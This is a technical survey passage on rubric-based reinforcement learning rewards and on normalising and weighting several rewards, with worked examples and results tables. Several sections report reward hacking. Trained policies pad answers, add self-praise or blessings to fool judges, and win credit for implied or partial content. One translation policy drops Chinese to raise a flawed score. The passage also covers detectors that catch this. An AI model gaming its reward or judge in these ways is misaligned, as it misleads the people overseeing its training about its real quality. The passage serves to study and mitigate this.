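In the main experiments, the policy did better overall when the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall mark than when the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria. It also beat a policy trained on marks given without a rubric, by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using the same generic rubric for every question worked less well than writing one for each question. In a separate test, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench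 score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Having enough criteria therefore seems to matter more than weighting them carefully.

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judges most. They trained policies with judges of several sizes, and the policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges used rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 when they didn't. The largest gain, 0.047, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which had been the worst source of rewards but became nearly as good as the larger judges.

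There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both provided the training rewards and graded the responses afterwards. HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, so a policy that learns to mention whatever a rubric is likely to list will do well on it. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because its questions are multiple choice, but the gain there is much smaller.

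### Letting a program check some of the criteria

Many rubrics mix criteria that a program can check with others that need a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) train models to answer questions about images such as charts, documents and geometry diagrams, and they send each criterion to either a program or a judge. If a criterion requires the response to give a certain time, a language model finds the time in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. For a criterion that depends on meaning, the same model acts as the judge and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

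The model that extracts the time from the response isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value when the response leaves it out. It isn't given the image either, so it can't answer the question itself and credit the response with that answer. Zhao and colleagues suspected a similar fault in large mathematics judges.

Yu and colleagues also set the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so that minor criteria can't make up for serious failures. Under this rule, the response that recommends 780 mEq of bicarbonate would earn nothing, but so would the one that recommends 150 mEq, because it leaves out the calculation, which the rubric also labels as essential. Strict rules like this work only if the criteria labeled essential really are essential, such as the recipient in a tool call that sends an email.

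On 15 benchmarks, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 73.5 before training. After training separately on three datasets with a rule as the only reward, it averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. With the mixed rubric reward, it averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The gains over the rule, 0.8 to 1.7 points, are consistent but small, and Yu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint from each run. The mixed reward also differs from the rule in its criteria, its judge and the way it combines scores, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

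In a separate audit, Yu and colleagues gave the scoring model ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, and counted how often it credited bad responses with criteria they didn't meet.

| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Credit with no final answer | Credit for plausible wrong answers | Credit for adversarial responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks the extracted value | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
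| Judge decides instead of the program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Model also sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Model also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

On ordinary responses, the four set-ups are almost equal, and replacing the program with a judge looks slightly better. The program does better only on responses written to earn undeserved credit, which are the ones that training would reinforce. The audit also shows that a program isn't enough by itself, because a language model still has to find the value and can return one that the response never gave as its answer.

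### A rubric for one step of an agent's work

A rubric can also score the intermediate steps toward an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that such rubrics are meant to catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. For an agent, they could also distinguish a good search from a bad one when both lead to a wrong answer.

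In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard rewarded a search agent for how well it rewrites a user's question as a query. They first had experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The criteria are whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeps names and other key details (0.25), is specific (0.25) and is well formed (0.15). Before training, the team checked that a judge using this rubric ranked rewrites in the same order as the experts.

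The full reward combines the rubric score with a rule:

R = a × R_retrieval + (1 − a) × R_rubric

R_retrieval is higher when passages containing a known answer appear near the top of the search results, and lower when the query drops words from the question or is badly formed. Suppose a rewrite finds no useful passage but scores 2, 1, 1 and 2 on the rubric. Its rubric score is 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75, and with a = 0.7 its reward is 0.225. Another unsuccessful rewrite with a lower rubric score earns less, so GRPO can still learn from the pair.

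| Query | Answer in the top three results | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 71.9% | |
| Rewriter trained on hit or miss | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Rewriter trained on the retrieval rule | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Rewriter trained on the rule and rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 43.9–44.6% |

Training the rewriter with a rubric gave a gain of about two points over leaving the question alone. This gain held for all three values of a that the team tried. Bansal and colleagues emphasise the six-point gain over the rewriter trained on hits and misses, but that rewriter did worse than leaving the question alone. The rubric hardly changed how many groups had unequal rewards, which suggests that it helped by rewarding better rewrites and not just by producing more varied scores. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher.

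The experiment used general-knowledge questions with stored answers, although the method is meant for fields such as finance, where such answers may not exist. It also scored only a single step. Scoring an agent that takes dozens of steps would give the judge many more chances to make mistakes, and a policy could earn points for steps that look sensible but don't help complete the task.

### When the judge credits what isn't there

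In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, measured how much of a policy's progress on a rubric is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same responses against the same rubrics without influencing training.

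Every 25 training steps, the team looked for new credits, which are criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier. It then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
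| Agreement with the checkers before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate early in training | 39% | 63% | 15–21% | 19–28% |
| Exploitation rate late in training | 65% | 75% | no upward trend | no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the checkers' score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close. Larger policies had the same problem. When trained on medicine with the weak judge, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the checkers gave their responses higher scores overall.

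The rate that rose from 39% to 65% covers only new credits, so it doesn't show that two-thirds of the policy's total reward was undeserved. The rate could also rise without any new exploit. If the judge makes random mistakes, some criteria will switch from not met to met at every check. Once the policy stops improving, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits.

HealthBench scores are separate evidence that the weak judge did harm. With that judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. It still ended above its starting score, which these figures imply was about 0.23. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run.

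The 15–21% for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret because some of the credits that the three checkers rejected may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using a score that weights passes and failures equally. On this measure, GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the checkers. It scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and they scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. However, the experts marked responses from older models, not from a policy that had been trained against a judge.

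Across the four runs, the checkers unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted these into three types:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36.0%). The response does only part of what the criterion requires, like the bicarbonate response that shows its calculation but never gives the lower dose.
- **Credit for something implied** (34.6%). The response never makes the required point, but the judge infers it. A judge might assume that anyone who recommends 150 mEq knows the danger of overcorrection.
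- **Credit for something related** (29.4%). The response covers the right topic without making the required claim, as when a general warning about side effects passes for a warning about overcorrection.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. GPT-5.4, one of the checkers, described each mistake for this analysis, following instructions written on the assumption that the training judge was wrong. The analysis therefore can't identify cases where the checkers were too strict.

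In the largest group, a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the response did only one. Splitting such a criterion in two should make the grading mistake less likely, and Chen and colleagues describe rubrics made entirely of such minimal yes-or-no items. The only drawback is a longer rubric. Splitting wouldn't help with content that the response only implies. For those cases, a clearer instruction to credit only what the response states seems more promising. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test either change.

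### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this by comparing responses from the original model with those from the policy trained on medicine with the strong judge. The three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the same responses without it.

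Without the rubric, the checkers marked each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall mark fell by 1.02. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall mark still fell with the strong judge, but by less than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

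Part of this reversal may come from the instructions for judging without a rubric. They required checkers to mark down a response that lists many points and gets several wrong, and they defined factual correctness by the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, and three or four errors earn a 3. A response with 10 claims and one error would therefore score higher than a response with 30 claims and three errors, although 10% of the claims in each are wrong. This may be a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours short responses. The result shows that the rubric and a reasonable general standard rank the two models differently. It doesn't show that every reader would prefer the original model, and no patients or doctors compared the two models' responses.

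The rubrics favour length because they mostly reward responses for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while 8.6% depended on avoiding something, such as a false claim. Rubric writers can list the facts a good response needs, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

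Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including something and one for avoiding false claims. A short, accurate response meets three of the nine and avoids false claims, so it scores 0.4. The policy then adds a paragraph that meets two more criteria but contains an error. The score rises to 0.6 if the judge misses the error and to 0.5 if the judge catches it, so GRPO reinforces the longer response either way.

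The trained policy changed as you would expect from this example. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its medical responses became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one, and they contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the effect would disappear.

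HealthBench scores can't show whether the longer responses are better, because 76.1% of the benchmark's weight also rewards including something. The same problem affects the earlier gains. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, but HealthBench puts little weight on avoiding mistakes, so it would be unlikely to show a difference. Some of their pitfalls also reward adding content. For example, a response avoids the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric by including a warning.

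### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every criterion with three expensive models is impractical for most developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions, and compute how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in the prompt:

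Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap Δ is normally negative, since the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in its context. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, then Δ = −0.4, and a token is typically e^(−0.4) ≈ 67% as probable without the rubric. As Δ approaches zero, the policy behaves without the rubric much as it does with it.

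The policy could follow a rubric before any training. When the original model had the medical rubric in its prompt, the checkers gave its responses an average score of 0.75, higher than any trained policy reached without seeing the rubric. Training therefore mostly has to teach the policy to meet the rubric when it isn't in the prompt.

The gap correlated with the checkers' score at between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. With the weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising. For the seven-billion-parameter medical policy, both the gap and the checkers' score were best at step 250. Across the three policy sizes, a developer who stopped at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the checkers' best score. One who stopped at the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%, which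 is also fairly little. The gap is therefore mainly useful for detecting when further training has become pointless.

The gap can't show what the rubric leaves out, because it is measured against the policy's own behaviour when the policy tries to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, but the checkers preferred the original model when they judged without the rubric.

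### Planting a bias to see when it spreads

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant a known bias instead. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

biased reward = rubric score + α × b

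Here b is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a fixed format, blessings, and the policy's praise for its own response. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased reward and tracked the rubric score separately. They considered hacking to have started at the step where the two scores had clearly diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

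The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In the table, the odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. The benchmark is IFBench for instruction-following, where training without a planted bias scored 33.3, and HealthBench for medicine, where it scored 47.4.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began (step) | Detector's estimate (step) | Benchmark score |
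|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 23.7 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | 36.1 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when the feature was more closely associated with good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric score reinforces the feature along with the good work around it. How often the untrained policy produced each feature probably matters too, as the exposure results from mathematics would suggest. The team thinks hacking didn't occur in two runs because the untrained policy rarely produced the feature.

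Self-praise was the form of hacking that took longest to appear, yet it did the most damage. It left the policy scoring lower than before training, when it scored 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on medicine. A general test may not show this damage. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model compares chat responses, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bias.

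The detector in the table is an agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate rubric scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and measures how common that feature was at different steps. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for the best of four versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a self-praising response looks harmless until someone notices that nearly all the responses have become like it.

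All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, with a feature that is easy to describe. Gradual padding with plausible but false medical claims would be harder to find, because the detector would need to identify the claims as false.

### Changing the rubric during training

The author of a fixed rubric has to guess what the policy will write, and training can produce responses that nobody expected. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two attempts to deal with this. *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025) reports that policies added long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposes criteria against this. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) adds criteria during training, based on pairwise comparisons of responses.

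For example, if a policy trained to answer medical questions began adding a page of general advice to every response, comparison with a shorter response could reveal the padding, and a new criterion could penalise it. GRPO still works when the rubric changes if the judge applies the new criterion to every rollout in a group. But the average reward would no longer be comparable between steps, so a developer would need a fixed outside test to tell whether the policy was improving.

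Mahmoud and colleagues kept their rubrics fixed. They suggest updating the rubrics, giving some kinds of criteria more weight, or adding criteria against specific mistakes, but it isn't known whether any of these would have stopped the decline in factual correctness. Updates also depend on which differences the model comparing the responses identifies. If that model tends to choose longer responses, the new criteria will probably reward even more content.

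## How should several rewards be combined into one?

Developers usually want several things from a policy at once, such as correct answers in a fixed format and under a length limit. The common method is to give each reward a weight and add them up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

GRPO then treats R as a single reward. Its division by the group's standard deviation can distort or even cancel the priorities that the weights seem to express. Several research teams have proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them. This has produced modest gains in most comparisons, but it can make a judge's random fluctuations count as much as correctness.

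### When two goals count no more than one

Suppose a policy writes two rollouts per prompt, and each can earn one point for the correct answer and one for the right format. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces a rollout that met both goals no more strongly than a rollout that met just one.

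In larger groups the problem is milder, because totals of 0, 1 and 2 within one group get different advantages. But rollouts with the same total always get the same advantage, even if one is correct and badly formatted and the other is wrong and well formatted. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that this holds for any number of rewards. This isn't necessarily a fault, because two rollouts with the same total are equally good if the weights are right.

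### The reward that varies most takes over

However, the weights are often wrong because their effect depends on how much each reward varies. Suppose the total reward is a correctness score of 0 or 1 plus a judge's clarity score from 0 to 10.

| Rollout | Correctness | Judge's mark | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, correctness weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −1.00 | +0.33 |
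| B | 1 | 5 | −0.33 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | 9 | +1.67 | +0.33 |
| D | 0 | 6 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

With equal weights, training discourages the two correct answers and strongly reinforces a clear but wrong one. Even with five times the weight on correctness, the wrong answer C does as well as the correct answer A.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of their sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy would learn little about the reward that varies less.

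A weight can also have no effect. If all four rollouts are wrong, only the judge's marks differ, and multiplying them by 0.1 shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so the normalized advantages don't change. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this problem in agents that received an extra reward at every step. Training collapsed at every weight tried across a tenfold range, with advantages of about ±7 to ±9 each time.

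### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, change the order of the calculation. Their method has three steps:

1. Within each group, subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the weights, if there are any, and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

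The table applies this to groups of two rollouts. Each pair lists the format score, then the correctness score. The last column is calculated with these four groups as the whole batch.

| Scores of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO after step 2 | GDPO after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 | −0.82 and +0.82 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 | −1.63 and +1.63 |
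| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 | −0.82 and +0.82 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Meeting two goals now counts twice as much as meeting one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so their figures after step 2 are ±0.71 and ±1.41.) The batch step keeps advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge. When the groups are of equal size, the batch mean is always zero, so this step only changes the scale.

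Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO does better than GRPO when all the totals in a group are equal. Their example has three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO learns nothing from them, and they write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero, as in the table's last row.

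MO-GRPO, which came out a few months earlier, uses only the first two steps, with equal weights. If the n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards), however much each one varies.

### How much separate normalisation helps

For tool calls, Liu and colleagues used the training data, correctness score and format score from Qian and colleagues. The table gives averages over five training runs. Accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on three parts of BFCL.

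| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO gained 2.6 points over GRPO on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger one. With GRPO's weighted sum but without its division, the smaller model never learned the format, although its correctness reward in training rose as high as with GDPO.

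In mathematics, a response earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and a separate reward of 1 if it was at most 4,000 tokens long. The results below are for AIME 2024.

| Policy | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

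GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO while keeping more responses short. With the smallest policy, it also did better than GRPO on all four of the other benchmarks, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of them with each of the other policies.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on programming with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short, correct programs. On four benchmarks, the share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the share of tests passed was almost the same for both methods, but with GDPO, responses exceeded the length limit 2.7 to 4.1 points less often and programs had errors 0.7 to 2.0 points less often.

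Results from other teams are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of adding and normalising, and found that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation but drifted down without it. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared GDPO and GRPO on programming with seven rewards. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. *What Broke & Why* describes four attempts with separate normalisation, none of which beat a single reward that depended on the answer being correct. Those are only a few runs by one person, but they fit the general picture of a small gain that is not guaranteed.

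### Fixing the scale or fixing the reward

The largest effect of separate normalisation comes from an experiment in which one reward was badly flawed. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with separate scores for accuracy and readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and it didn't check the language, so a policy could raise it by not writing Chinese. They then repeated the training with a readability score that heavily penalised text in any language other than Chinese. GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's translations with those of the untrained model.

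| Training | Not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without the division | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Normalising each reward separately nearly eliminated the failure without anyone having to notice it first. But once the penalty was in place, plain GRPO did about as well. MO-GRPO stopped the readability score from outweighing the accuracy score, which was high only for real translations. The readability score itself was still flawed, and balancing the two scores would not have helped if both had rewarded the same mistake.

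Removing the division made no difference here, because the larger reward still dominated the sum. Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, estimated once from older data. This prevented the hacking too, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. Giving each reward a sensible scale therefore mattered more than recalculating that scale in every group.

### Normalising against a frozen reference

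Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, use a fixed scale of this kind to train a medical assistant at Alibaba. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample many responses from the initial policy and record each reward's mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, the normalised reward is

r̃ = (r − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −5 to +5

Freezing μ and σ keeps the target stable early in training, when rewards change quickly. The limit removes outliers and also prevents a policy from gaining anything by pushing a reward more than five standard deviations above its starting average, which may restrain some reward hacking.

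A frozen scale can become outdated, though. Ichihara and colleagues warn that statistics differ between subject areas in translation, which can make learning unstable. Xu and colleagues don't test frozen normalisation by itself, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps. Their clearest numbers come from comparing ways of choosing weights after the rewards are on a common scale.

The first method adjusted the weights so that every reward made up an equal share of the total. This made the weights swing wildly. The policy learned formatting quickly, so the method cut the formatting weight and raised the weights for harder skills. The policy then forgot the formatting, and the weights swung back. Use of image search collapsed between steps 200 and 400.

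The replacement for equal shares raises a reward's weight when the policy is far below a target score or the scorer has little confidence in the policy's responses, and lowers it when the reward mostly duplicates others. Senior physicians compared the resulting models on 100 difficult cases without knowing which was which. They counted 21 severe errors with equal shares and 9 with the new weights. Equal shares plus extra instruction fine-tuning gave 13, and the difference between 13 and 9 could easily be chance.

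### Shifting weight to what the policy hasn't learned

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, which stands for stage-aware dynamic weighting, start from a related observation. In their tool-call training, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still rising. From then on, most of the remaining variation in correctness was noise. SAW measures how spread out each reward is over the batch with the coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean, and sets

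weight of reward k = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

If a fraction p of rollouts earn a 0/1 reward, its coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). For example, if 90% of rollouts are correct and 10% have the right format, the coefficients are 0.33 for correctness and 3 for format, so format gets 90% of the weight. Rewards that can be negative, such as the correctness score for tool calls, first need shifting so that their minimum is about zero.

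SAW can apply these weights to the rewards before GRPO or to the separate advantages in GDPO. He et al. tested both options on tool calls and on summaries of Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring the summaries for quality and conciseness.

| Method | Tool calls, 1.5B | Tool calls, 3B | Summaries, 1.5B (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
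| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

SAW improved results in every column, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points on tool calls, and added less than 3% to training time. A competing method that calculates a separate gradient for each reward added 159% to 189% to it and did no better overall. SAW's gains are small, and He and colleagues averaged repeated tests, which don't show how much results vary between training runs. Gemini also supplied the training rewards for the summaries. With the 3B model, GDPO alone did slightly worse than GRPO, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found on a similar task.

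A reward that almost no rollout earns has a very high coefficient of variation, so SAW would give it more weight whether it marks a difficult skill or a rare mistake by the scorer. A high coefficient of variation therefore doesn't always mean that training on the reward is useful.

### When 0.71 beats a correct answer

Separate normalisation also has a weakness, which is worst for judges with continuous scores. For example, a judge that scores responses from 0 to 1 might give four rollouts scores that differ by only 0.01.

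| Rollout | Correctness | Judge's score | Normalised correctness | Normalised judge's score | Sum | Plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

A meaningless difference in the judge's scores cancels the difference in correctness, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Plain GRPO handles this case well because it adds the rewards before normalizing them. He et al. give a similar example in which GDPO inflates random differences of ±0.05 to ±1.41, enough to reverse the order of two rollouts. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with one reward. The minimum noise in the update, measured as mean squared error, is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples this minimum.

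A larger weight on correctness helps. With a weight of 2, the sums become +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the others. Weights also have a more predictable effect in GDPO than in GRPO. If all four rollouts were correct, GRPO would enlarge the differences in the judge's scores to ±1 whatever the judge's weight. With a weight of 0.1 on the judge, GDPO would limit them to ±0.1 before the batch step, so they would have little effect compared with groups where correctness varied.

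Doubling the weight on correctness also corrects the ranking in the earlier example with marks from 0 to 10. With separate normalisation and equal weights, the wrong answer C still ranks first at +0.60, ahead of the correct answers B at +0.47 and A at −0.07. With the doubled weight, A and B score +0.93 and +1.47, and the wrong answers score −0.40 and −2.00.

A threshold deals with the noise more directly. A developer can have the judge score the same response many times and measure the standard deviation of the scores. If it is 0.03, the program can treat any group with a smaller standard deviation as a tie. The group in the table has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the judge would have no influence on it. A gentler version adds 0.03 to the denominator, which shrinks the judge's advantages from ±1 to ±0.14. Rounding scores to one decimal place is simpler but less reliable, because it would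 turn 0.74 and 0.75 into 0.7 and 0.8.

Removing the division leaves the judge's differences at ±0.005 and correctness at ±0.5, so correctness determines the order. But the rewards' original scales then matter again, which can lead to failures like Liu and colleagues' 0% for format. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also argues that the division speeds up learning by adapting the size of each update to the prompt. In its experiments, the benefit was greatest in the middle of training and on harder problems. Dividing by a frozen standard deviation is a compromise that gives each reward a sensible scale without enlarging small differences, provided GRPO doesn't divide the total by the group's standard deviation afterwards.

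CorrGRPO, another compromise, comes from Hu and colleagues. It adds the rewards as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between them, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. If only the judge's scores vary, the sum is 1 and the differences stay at ±0.005. CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points on programming tasks. However, every rollout in a group has the same denominator, so a large reward can still determine which rollouts rank highest. The method also fails on the group in the table, where correctness and the judge's score have a correlation of −1. The correlations then add up to zero, and the formula divides by little more than the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

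### Rewards that measure the same thing

Equal weights after normalisation don't guarantee equal influence if some rewards are correlated. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to a rule for correctness and three judge scores, for clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Each pair of judge scores has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because long responses score higher on all three, but none of the scores is correlated with the rule. Under Ichihara and colleagues' general formula for MO-GRPO, the rule then has a correlation of 0.34 with the advantage and each judge score has one of 0.88, so the advantage mostly reflects the judge's scores.

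Xu and colleagues' penalty for duplication corrects this by dividing each reward's weight by 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the other rewards. Each judge score here would have a weight of 1/2.6 ≈ 0.38, and all four rewards would have a correlation of 0.68 with the combined reward.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability. Normalising gives a judge that the policy can fool the same influence as a rule that it can't, so a developer who trusts the rule more has to give it a larger weight.

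### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

A weighted sum can't express every preference, even when the rewards are perfectly scaled. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways, each scored for completeness and brevity.

| Answer | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One line | 0.0 | 1.0 |

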